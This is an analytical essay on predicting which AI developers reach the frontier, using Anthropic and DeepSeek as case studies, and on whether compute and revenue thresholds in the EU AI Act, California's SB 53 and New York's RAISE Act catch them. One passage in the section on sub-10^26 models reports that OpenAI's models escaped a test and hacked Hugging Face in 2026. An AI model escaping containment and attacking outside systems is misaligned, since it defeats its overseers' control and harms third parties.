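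Prediction markets can account for unreleased models because traders can use rumours, hiring news and anything else they know. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people have bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month or year. When a contract that pays $1 if a company wins costs 60 cents, traders think that company has roughly a 60% chance.

These markets have usually settled according to rankings from LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Those rankings measure the frontier differently from a capability index. GPT-5 took first place on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 7 August 2025, but within hours traders on Polymarket had made Google the favourite to be first on LMArena at the end of the month.

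There seems to be no published measurement of how accurately these markets have predicted the leading AI company. Even a good record might not show forecasting skill, because the same company often stays in front for months and a trader can do well by backing it. A fair test would compare market prices with the forecast that the current leader will stay ahead, using the same ranking and interval.

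The markets are also of little use for finding newcomers. They list the companies that traders already consider contenders and usually group the rest under "other". The price of "other" is an estimate of the chance that an unlisted company will lead, but it does not identify which company a regulator should watch.

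## What the indicators showed about Anthropic and DeepSeek before they became prominent

A prediction market would once have grouped both Anthropic and DeepSeek under "other". Forecasters could have identified each company from public information, in some cases more than a year before it reached the frontier, but the useful clues differed. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and raised money from investors. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, hired mostly young graduates and took no outside money until 2026.

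To measure lead time, we need the date each company reached the frontier. For Anthropic it is 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek has never been first, so its date depends on the looser definition. The natural choice is 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model three points behind the best one available.

### Anthropic, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the best evidence about Anthropic was in the author lists of OpenAI's papers. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders had worked on the GPT-3 paper, including its first and last authors, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Brown, Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had also written OpenAI's main paper on scaling laws, with six others. Anyone who compared those lists with Anthropic's founders could see that the new company had people who knew how to build the largest language models of the time.

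In May 2021 Anthropic announced its first funding round, $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It raised another $580 million in April 2022, but the model it had described in its December 2021 research had only 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. Anthropic later said that it had finished a first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, so the public had no product to test until March 2023.

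Someone following Anthropic in late 2022 also had a good reason to lower their estimate of its chances. Most of the $580 million had come from people at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November, and it wasn't obvious who would pay for the next model.

The evidence became much stronger in 2023. In February Google said it would build large clusters of chips for Anthropic. In April the press reported that Anthropic had told investors about a planned model that would need about 10²⁵ FLOP and tens of thousands of chips. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Claude 2, released in July, was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4 and a little over half of that used for PaLM 2. The estimate is rough because Anthropic hadn't published a figure. Even if it was too high by a factor of two, Anthropic had, in its third year, trained a model on a scale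 that very few other organisations had reached.

Claude 3 Opus then took the lead in February 2024, which made Anthropic's prominence obvious without any indicator. It was still hard to predict whether Anthropic would lead again, as it did in June 2026. Revenue was probably the best public hint, since Epoch AI had projected in early 2026 that Anthropic's would soon overtake OpenAI's. Anthropic's computing power had also grown faster than OpenAI's during 2025, by about 5.7 times compared with 4.6 times, but Epoch AI published its estimates too late to help with the prediction.

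### DeepSeek, 2019 to January 2025

DeepSeek's parent is High-Flyer, a fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 to trade shares using machine learning. 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that the fund built a computer with 1,100 AI chips in 2019 for about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) on a second one with about 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's best AI chips. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the second computer had 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard design at half the total cost, because it used simpler servers and far fewer network switches.

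An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, the whole cluster could have matched GPT-4's training compute in:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about six months

The same calculation for GPT-3 gives less than three days. Both figures are optimistic, because High-Flyer designed the cluster mainly for smaller models and split it into two zones with few links between them. But a hedge fund with enough hardware to train GPT-3 in about a week was very unusual in 2021.

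The few people who knew about the plan doubted it would succeed. Fortune (2025) quotes a Financial Times interview in which one of Liang's business partners recalled him as a nerdy man with a terrible haircut, talking about building a 10,000-chip cluster. "We didn't take him seriously," the partner said, because they thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could build one.

High-Flyer announced its move into large models in April 2023 and named the new organisation DeepSeek in May. That month Liang gave his first public interview, in which he said that the goal was AGI, that DeepSeek would publish most of its results, and that venture capitalists were wary because they wanted products quickly. The article cited a Chinese business magazine's estimate that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 AI chips, and High-Flyer was one of them. By the end of May 2023, anyone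 who read Chinese could have learned DeepSeek's aim, its source of funding and the size of its main computer.

The first technical evidence to attract much attention abroad was DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 6 May 2024. It uses 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to:

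6 × 2.1 × 10¹⁰ × 8.1 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V2 with a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4, a comparison published the day after V2's release in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). V2 slightly beat Meta's Llama 3 70B on a set of mathematics problems, by 43.6% to 42.2%, with about a fifth of the training compute. It was also cheap to use, mainly because DeepSeek had found a way to reduce the memory needed to process and generate text. DeepSeek charged about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu cut one of its prices within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

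DeepSeek previewed R1 in November and released its next general model, V3, on 26 December. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores of 88.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 59.1% on GPQA, comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report became famous for putting the training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said the figure excluded the cost of all earlier research and experiments.

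Many people doubted the figure, but the report gives enough detail to check it. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training on a trillion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, which works out at 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. That is about 35% of the top 16-bit speed of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That rate is ordinary for a large training run, so the reported hours are believable. Those hours don't show what it cost to create DeepSeek. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) mentions expert estimates that its true computing costs were around half a billion dollars.

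R1 was V3 with further training in reasoning. Epoch AI estimates R1's total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that had published Patel and Nishball's article, was less surprised by DeepSeek's efficiency, because GPT-4o was already eight months old and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling.

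DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 2 have the same estimated training compute. In July 2023, that amount made Claude 2 one of the three largest training runs. When R1 was released eighteen months later, it was about a tenth of what Meta had used to train Llama 3 405B. Training compute was therefore a useful signal for Anthropic but almost no use for DeepSeek.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

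Zegart and Johnston found affiliations for 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. More than half of the 201 (111) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Liang said in 2023 that the core technical jobs went mainly to new graduates and people a year or two out of university.

Zegart and Johnston dispute the idea that DeepSeek's team was inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for contributors to OpenAI's o1 system card. The DeepSeek authors also scored slightly higher on the h-index, which measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has.

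I would not put much weight on that comparison.

The data come from OpenAlex, the same catalogue that failed to find Anthropic's papers, and it seems to have merged some researchers with other people of the same name. In the data, the average author has 61 publications, which is a lot for a recent graduate, and the authors' current employers include a children's hospital in Boston. The study also shows Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, whereas profiles of Liang describe a career in China. If such errors are common, the team was younger and more local than the figures suggest.

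A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors on seven papers. The share with careers entirely in China was almost unchanged at 53.5%, but the median citation count had risen to 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own work from 2025. A high citation count in 2026 is therefore partly a result of R1's success and couldn't have been used to predict it.

### When each indicator first pointed to the two companies

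The table gives the earliest date on which an outsider could have used each indicator.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Lead time | DeepSeek | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders from a leading laboratory | May 2021, company announced | 33 months | Never | None |
| Stated aim of building general AI | May 2021, company announced | 33 months | April 2023, High-Flyer's announcement | 21 months |
| Access to many chips | February 2023, Google agreement | 13 months | May 2023, Liang's interview | 20 months |
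| $1 billion raised | Early 2023 | About 12 months | Mid-2026 | About 17 months late |
| Test scores | Summer 2023, within six points of the leader | About 7 months | November 2024, R1 preview | 2 months |
| Training compute near the largest runs | October 2023, Claude 2 estimate | 4 months | Never | None |
| Publications | Not in OpenAlex by March 2025 | None | May 2024, V2 report | 8 months |
| 1,000 employees | Early 2025 | About a year late | Not by January 2025 | None |

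Only a stated aim and access to chips gave more than a year's notice of both companies. The 2020 survey showed that stated aims have very low precision, so access to chips looks like the better signal, but the evidence about chips was vague for both companies. DeepSeek's known hardware in 2024 came to roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents (10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s used for V3), while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. An outsider could tell that DeepSeek had an unusual amount of computing power for a start-up, but not whether it had 1% or 10% of OpenAI's.

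The two sets of lead times are also measured up to different levels of success. If coming within six points of the leader had counted as reaching the frontier for Anthropic, it would have done so in summer 2023, and all its lead times would be about seven months shorter.

### Who noticed early

Anthropic's investors were the first to back it, in 2021, when they had little to go on except the founders and their plans. The American government took notice in May 2023, when the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the risks of AI. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, agreed to a set of voluntary safety commitments. As a prediction of the top three developers of November 2026, that list of seven has a recall of 100% and a precision of 43%. It included Anthropic seven months before Claude 3 Opus took the lead, but it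 included no Chinese companies.

Several people noticed DeepSeek before R1. 于 relied on the chips and Liang's account of his plans. Patel and Nishball concluded from V2's price, design and training compute that Chinese companies were now competitive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was one of the first people to take DeepSeek seriously in public. A week after V2's release, he wrote in *Import AI 372* that DeepSeek had "a team that deeply understands the infrastructure required to train ambitious models" (Clark, 2024). In late 2024 ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch", citing its string of technical advances and the R1 preview.

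These writers deserve credit, but correct predictions are easy to remember. Patel and Nishball's article also praised Microsoft's small Phi models and its WizardLM team, and called the software company Databricks extremely competent at training models. Neither company has led the field since. To measure the precision of expert commentary, someone would have to score every laboratory that these writers recommended.

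### Missing signals and ignored ones

Some gaps in the table reflect a signal that did not exist. DeepSeek had no funding rounds before 2026, and its founder, Liang, had not worked at a leading laboratory. In July 2024 he told 于 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the real constraint was American restrictions on chip exports. Searching investment databases more carefully would not have helped, so cases like this need a different indicator.

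Anthropic's absence from OpenAlex was slightly different, because anyone who visited the company's website would have found its papers in minutes.

Other signals were public, and the shock in January 2025 came more from most people ignoring them than from secrecy. Information about High-Flyer's chips appeared in a Chinese interview 20 months before R1. DeepSeek published the V2 report in English and made the model free to download, and some of China's largest companies then cut their prices. Yet PitchBook's rankings of AGI start-ups, published five months after V2, left DeepSeek out.

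Ignoring DeepSeek in 2021 or 2023 was not necessarily foolish. Liang's business partner thought that only giant companies could train large AI models, and most hedge funds with an AI side project could not have done it. By May 2024 there was less reason to ignore DeepSeek, because it had released a model that anyone could test.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

Whether DeepSeek still counts as a success depends on the date at which it is judged. It ranked fourth on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2024 and seventh in mid-August 2026. According to its list of releases (DeepSeek, 2025), it released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the full version of V4-Pro in August. The language models it released in September and October both belong to the smaller, cheaper Flash range.

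DeepSeek's main strength now seems to be value for money. Willison notes that Artificial Analysis ranked the July version of V4-Flash above MiniMax's M3, a model with 40% more parameters, and thought it might offer the most intelligence for its price. In October DeepSeek followed it with V4.1-Flash-1017, which it described as faster, less wordy and more capable (Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026)).

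DeepSeek has also given up at least some of its financial independence. According to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), it raised about 50 billion yuan (around $7 billion) in its first outside round, at a valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of that, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. By 22 October a second round was approaching $15 billion (Zhang, *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL*, 2026). Company records from November list China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026).

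If the second round closes at that size, DeepSeek will have raised about $22 billion in a year, roughly what xAI had raised by September 2025. A forecaster who relies on funding would now rate DeepSeek very highly, but almost two years after it released R1. Governments are also already aware of the company. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an October order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal purchasing.

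### Would a combined rule have caught both?

A forecaster might try to do better by requiring all three of experienced people, capital and access to chips. Large technology companies such as Google and Alibaba pass almost any version of this test, but they are easy to identify without it, so it matters more how well the test works for start-ups.

Under a strict version of the indicators, applied at the end of 2023, a start-up passes if it has founders from a leading laboratory, $1 billion from investors and public evidence of access to at least 10,000 advanced chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection pass. Inflection meets the chip requirement because it had announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s that June. DeepSeek fails the requirements for founders and investment.

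Using the $1 billion cut-off alone gives the same three companies, because companies that meet one of the three conditions tend to meet the others. Well-known researchers attract investors, whose money pays for chips. Requiring all three conditions therefore adds much less information than it seems to.

The rule includes DeepSeek only if it accepts a home-grown team with experience of large-scale machine learning, and $100 million from either investors or a parent company. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, spent more than that on its second computer alone. This looser rule adds many more candidates. At least 16 start-ups had raised $100 million by the end of 2023, so with DeepSeek there are at least 17. How many of them pass depends on how many chips they have, and most start-ups rent their chips and don't disclose the number.

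The table counts a company as a hit if it has led or come within a few months of the leader at any time.

| Rule at the end of 2023 | Start-ups that pass | Hits | Precision | Newcomers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 67% | Anthropic |
| Looser, with public evidence of chips | 4 | 3 | 75% | Anthropic, DeepSeek |
| Looser, assuming that all could get chips | 17 | 5 | 29% | Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI, Moonshot |

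The middle row looks excellent, but only because I know how the story ended.

A forecaster in 2023 would have had no reason to relax the conditions in the specific way that admits DeepSeek, and the conditions in that row still exclude xAI and Moonshot. Moonshot is the more informative miss because it came close to the frontier in 2026, after DeepSeek's success had made a large stock of chips seem like the indicator to watch for in China. DeepSeek was the only one of the seven Chinese model start-ups of 2024 with a known reserve of 10,000 A100s, so a rule based on its example would have picked DeepSeek and rejected Moonshot.

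Two successes can't validate a rule of this kind, however well it fits them. Suppose someone checks ten yes-or-no features, each independently present in half of all AI start-ups. The chance that two start-ups picked at random share at least one of these features is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Anyone who looks for what Anthropic and DeepSeek had in common will almost certainly find something, even if it has nothing to do with why they succeeded.

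A fair test would set the rule first, then apply it to companies whose results nobody knows yet. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all have founders from leading laboratories, at least $1 billion, and deals or plans for large numbers of chips. In 2023 the strict rule picked two start-ups that had never been in first place, and one of them later reached it. At that rate, one or two of these three should reach first place. If none has come close by the end of 2028, the rule will look much weaker.

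## Legal thresholds tested as predictors

Lawmakers have already written rules of this kind. When they apply a law only above a certain amount of computing power or revenue, they rely on a prediction that the developers who come to matter will be above the line and most others below it. That prediction can be tested now rather than in 2028, because most of the developers a law should have covered are already known.

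### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act sets basic duties for developers of all general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception.

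The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. The act's criteria include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A model counts as having a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it.

California's law, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its threshold ten times higher. According to National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) using more than 10²⁶ operations. The most demanding duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

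New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes an earlier approach based on training costs, with thresholds of about $100 million for large models and $5 million for some smaller ones. The amended act instead uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

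Congress has not passed an equivalent. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026).

The EU's threshold is easier to change than California's because the Commission can amend it without new legislation. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust who was covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them.

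California's lawmakers knew that their threshold might miss some companies, and wrote in the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may become dangerous enough to need further legislation (reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Who the law should cover is still debated, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, includes that question among the design choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

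### The compute triggers run backwards

The table shows when each of seven developers would have crossed the two compute thresholds if both had always existed and applied worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic count as nearing the frontier when they first led Epoch AI's index, and the other five when they first came within three points of the best model. All the crossing dates are estimates and use the month of release. The table dates Claude 3 Opus to March 2024 because Anthropic released it on 4 March, although Epoch AI's data give 29 February.

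| Developer | Neared the frontier | Passed 10²⁵ FLOP (estimate) | Lead time | Passed 10²⁶ FLOP (estimate) | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2022 | March 2023, GPT-4 | 12 months late | February 2025, GPT-4.5 | 35 months late |
| Anthropic | March 2024 | March 2024, Claude 3 Opus | None | Perhaps April 2026, Mythos Preview | 25 months late |
| Google | May 2024 | December 2023, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 months | After February 2025 | At least 9 months late |
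| Meta | July 2024 | July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B | None | Not known to by the end of 2025 | At least 17 months late |
| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Not known to by the end of 2025 | At least 11 months late | Not known to by the end of 2025 | At least 11 months late |
| xAI | July 2025 | August 2024, Grok 2 | 11 months | February 2025, Grok 3 | 5 months |
| Alibaba | July 2025 | Probably September 2025, Qwen3-Max | 2 months late | Not known to by the end of 2025 | At least 5 months late |

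The EU's threshold would have identified four of the seven organisations by the time they neared the frontier, a recall of 57%. It would have identified only two of them, Google and xAI, before that point. California's threshold would have identified only xAI, a recall of 14%.

Some of these dates are much firmer than others. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. xAI published less about Grok 2, but the 20,000 H100s it rented to train the model could have done 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks at 40% of their top speed, so Grok 2 almost certainly exceeded the EU's threshold. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). The estimate for GPT-4.5, released later the same month, is closer to a guess.

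Alibaba's date depends on something the company has not disclosed. It trained Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run passed 10²⁵ FLOP if the model uses at least 46 billion parameters for each token:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁰

That would be under 5% of the total. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3-235B uses about 9%, so Qwen3-Max probably crossed the threshold. But Qwen3-235B was the model that brought Alibaba near the frontier, and the same rule puts it at only 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

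Release dates slightly understate how early both laws would have identified a developer, because their duties can begin while a model is still in training. If Llama 3.1 405B took 73 days to train, it passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 18 days, so the Commission would have heard about it before training ended. Anthropic would probably have had to give notice of Claude 3 Opus a few months before its release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, but by then GPT-3.5 had already taken first place.

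EU negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the best-known model above that level, so they had in effect set it just below the leading model of the day. Its success in identifying Google and xAI is therefore better evidence of its predictive value than its success in identifying OpenAI.

False alarms are harder to count because many developers don't publish their compute. Inflection said in November 2023 that its second model used about 10²⁵ FLOP, four months before Microsoft hired most of its staff. Training compute for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company has never been near first place. Both models are so close to the threshold that a small change in how regulators count operations would decide whether the law applied.

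DeepSeek is the most serious miss. R1 used less than half the EU's compute threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. The Commission could have designated R1 because of its test results or popularity, while California has no comparable power. But the Commission could hardly have done so on those grounds before the release, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

### The revenue condition

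The $500 million revenue threshold is meant to spare small companies from expensive duties, and it is a poor predictor. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, the year it first led Epoch AI's index, and probably passed $500 million in 2023. Even without the compute condition, the heavier duties would therefore have begun only in January 2024, 22 months after GPT-3.5 took the lead.

Anthropic would have waited just as long. Its annualised revenue rose from roughly $100 million to $1 billion during 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, its revenue for the year was:

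($1,000 million − $100 million) ÷ ln(10) ≈ $390 million

That is below the threshold, so Anthropic would not have counted as a large developer until January 2026, again 22 months after it first led. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million, which would have covered Anthropic a year sooner. Lawmakers raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the State Assembly's analysis.

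SB 53's $500 million revenue condition makes no difference for Google, Meta or Alibaba, which have had far more revenue than that for years. xAI probably qualifies too, because the law counts affiliates and Elon Musk controls other large companies. The condition affects independent start-ups, some of which now have billions to spend before they have anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

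The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, includes size thresholds of $1 billion in capital raised for AI, a $10 billion valuation and 500 employees working on AI, alongside thresholds for research spending, revenue and compute. Anthropic would have met the capital threshold alone in early 2023, about a year before it led. But the act would also require a company to have a system with frontier capabilities, which removes most of that lead time.

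### Leading models below 10²⁶ operations

The estimates in the table became less certain on 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Many of them used considerably less.

Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some strong models.

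Past estimates of Claude's training compute may therefore be too high. Outsiders estimate that Claude 3 Opus used about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it actually used half that, it was below the EU's threshold when it took first place, and Anthropic would count as a late catch. The threshold's recall would then fall from 57% to 43%.

"Most" still leaves room for a few larger models. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. The April 2026 date in the table relies on that guess. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models, but lowered that figure after Anthropic's statement. Although Nesov follows these numbers closely, the earlier estimate was at least three times too high for the models that turned out to be below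 10²⁶.

SB 53 counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers, though the 8-bit operation takes less work. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could do several times as many operations in the same time on the same chips, without necessarily getting a better model.

A company can also be covered while one of its capable models is not, because SB 53's incident-reporting rules apply to models above the 10²⁶ line. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The law did not cover the incident, which McCandlish blamed on the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ line. After the hack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

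Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but described its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That makes the proposal more credible, though the lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors.

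Moving the number buys time but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations when lawmakers wrote the threshold would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later:

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

A tenfold reduction in the threshold would then make up for only about two years of progress, or less if AI systems speed up research on algorithms, as McCandlish expects.

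Another option is to measure the model instead of the training run. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, and is even harder for outsiders to estimate than compute.

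### How many models a fixed number will catch

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP (both 90% intervals).

The forecast divides the total compute likely to go into training each year among runs of different sizes, in proportions based on past years, and counts the runs above each threshold. A few very large runs take a big share of the total, but as the total grows, it leaves room for many more runs that are smaller but still large, so the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year.

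Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It projected the size of the largest training run and the number of notable models per year, then assumed that the models' compute would be distributed below the largest run as it was from 2010 to 2024. Its middle scenario has about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if it booms.

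Even these counts leave out models, because Epoch AI includes only notable ones. For thresholds far below the frontier, the true total could be four times as high. Epoch AI also treats versions built on the same base as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once. A regulator that required a separate file for each version would have more work than the forecast suggests.

The number of models above the line can be much larger than the number of companies training them. If 15 developers each trained ten such models, a regulator would have 150 models to assess but only 15 organisations to keep track of. The large forecasts are therefore less of a problem for identifying who might reach the frontier than for a law like the EU's, whose duties attach to each model.

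Anthropic's statement also casts some doubt on the forecasts. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4, that would give about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, yet Anthropic, a leading developer, trained most of its models released that year with less than a twentieth of that. If others do the same, fewer models will cross the fixed thresholds than expected. This would ease the burden on regulators, but only because more of the capable models fell below the thresholds.

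### A threshold that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises automatically, covering every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Their median forecast under this threshold is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

Applied to past models, this rule does much better than a fixed one. GPT-4 was the largest known run in July 2023, so the cut-off was about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Claude 2, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴, exceeded it about eight months before Anthropic took the lead. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, then raised the cut-off to 5 × 10²⁴. Meta's Llama 3 70B passed that in April 2024, xAI's Grok 2 in August and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September. OpenAI and Google had qualified years earlier with record-sized runs. The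 rule would have identified six of the seven developers in the table in advance, a recall of 86%.

DeepSeek is again the exception, since R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP was slightly below the cut-off. If Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 5 × 10²⁵, R1 was at the cut-off. The rule also produces false positives, including Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi.

These results rely on estimates that outsiders published later. A relative rule needs much better information than a fixed one, because someone has to know the size of the largest training run in the world, which developers usually keep secret. A company also can't be sure in advance whether the law will apply to it, because that depends on what its rivals do. California's technology department has been told to avoid this sort of uncertainty.

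A worse problem arises if the most capable models don't come from the largest runs, because one wasteful run could then exempt a more efficient leader. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the cut-off would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, twice California's present line. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule could avoid this by using the lower of the relative cut-off and a fixed one, but the number of models covered would then start to climb again.

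### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They acknowledge that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and argue that regulators should use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what a developer has to do. Regulators would still miss risky models that fall below the threshold, but the developer of a model flagged unnecessarily would face little more than a notification and some tests.

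They argue that compute has a combination of features that other indicators lack. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Compute is a number, which leaves less room for argument than a test of "frontier capabilities", and outsiders can check it to some extent from chips, electricity and payments. A compute threshold also spares most small developers, who can't afford large runs. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold normally ends up with a weaker model.

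Compute thresholds still have an advantage in timing, because they can apply from the day training begins, whereas public benchmark indices miss internal models. Alongside Kaplan's essay, Anthropic published results for three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was considerably more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

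The link between compute and ability is weaker than it was when Heim and Koessler wrote. When the EU drafted its act, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of a model's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also get large gains from distillation, from training data that other models generate and from later stages of training, and the rules often omit some of that compute. If a small model learns from a large one, it isn't clear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Including it would bring many minor models under the rules, but excluding it would let a developer stay below the threshold by distilling a larger model.

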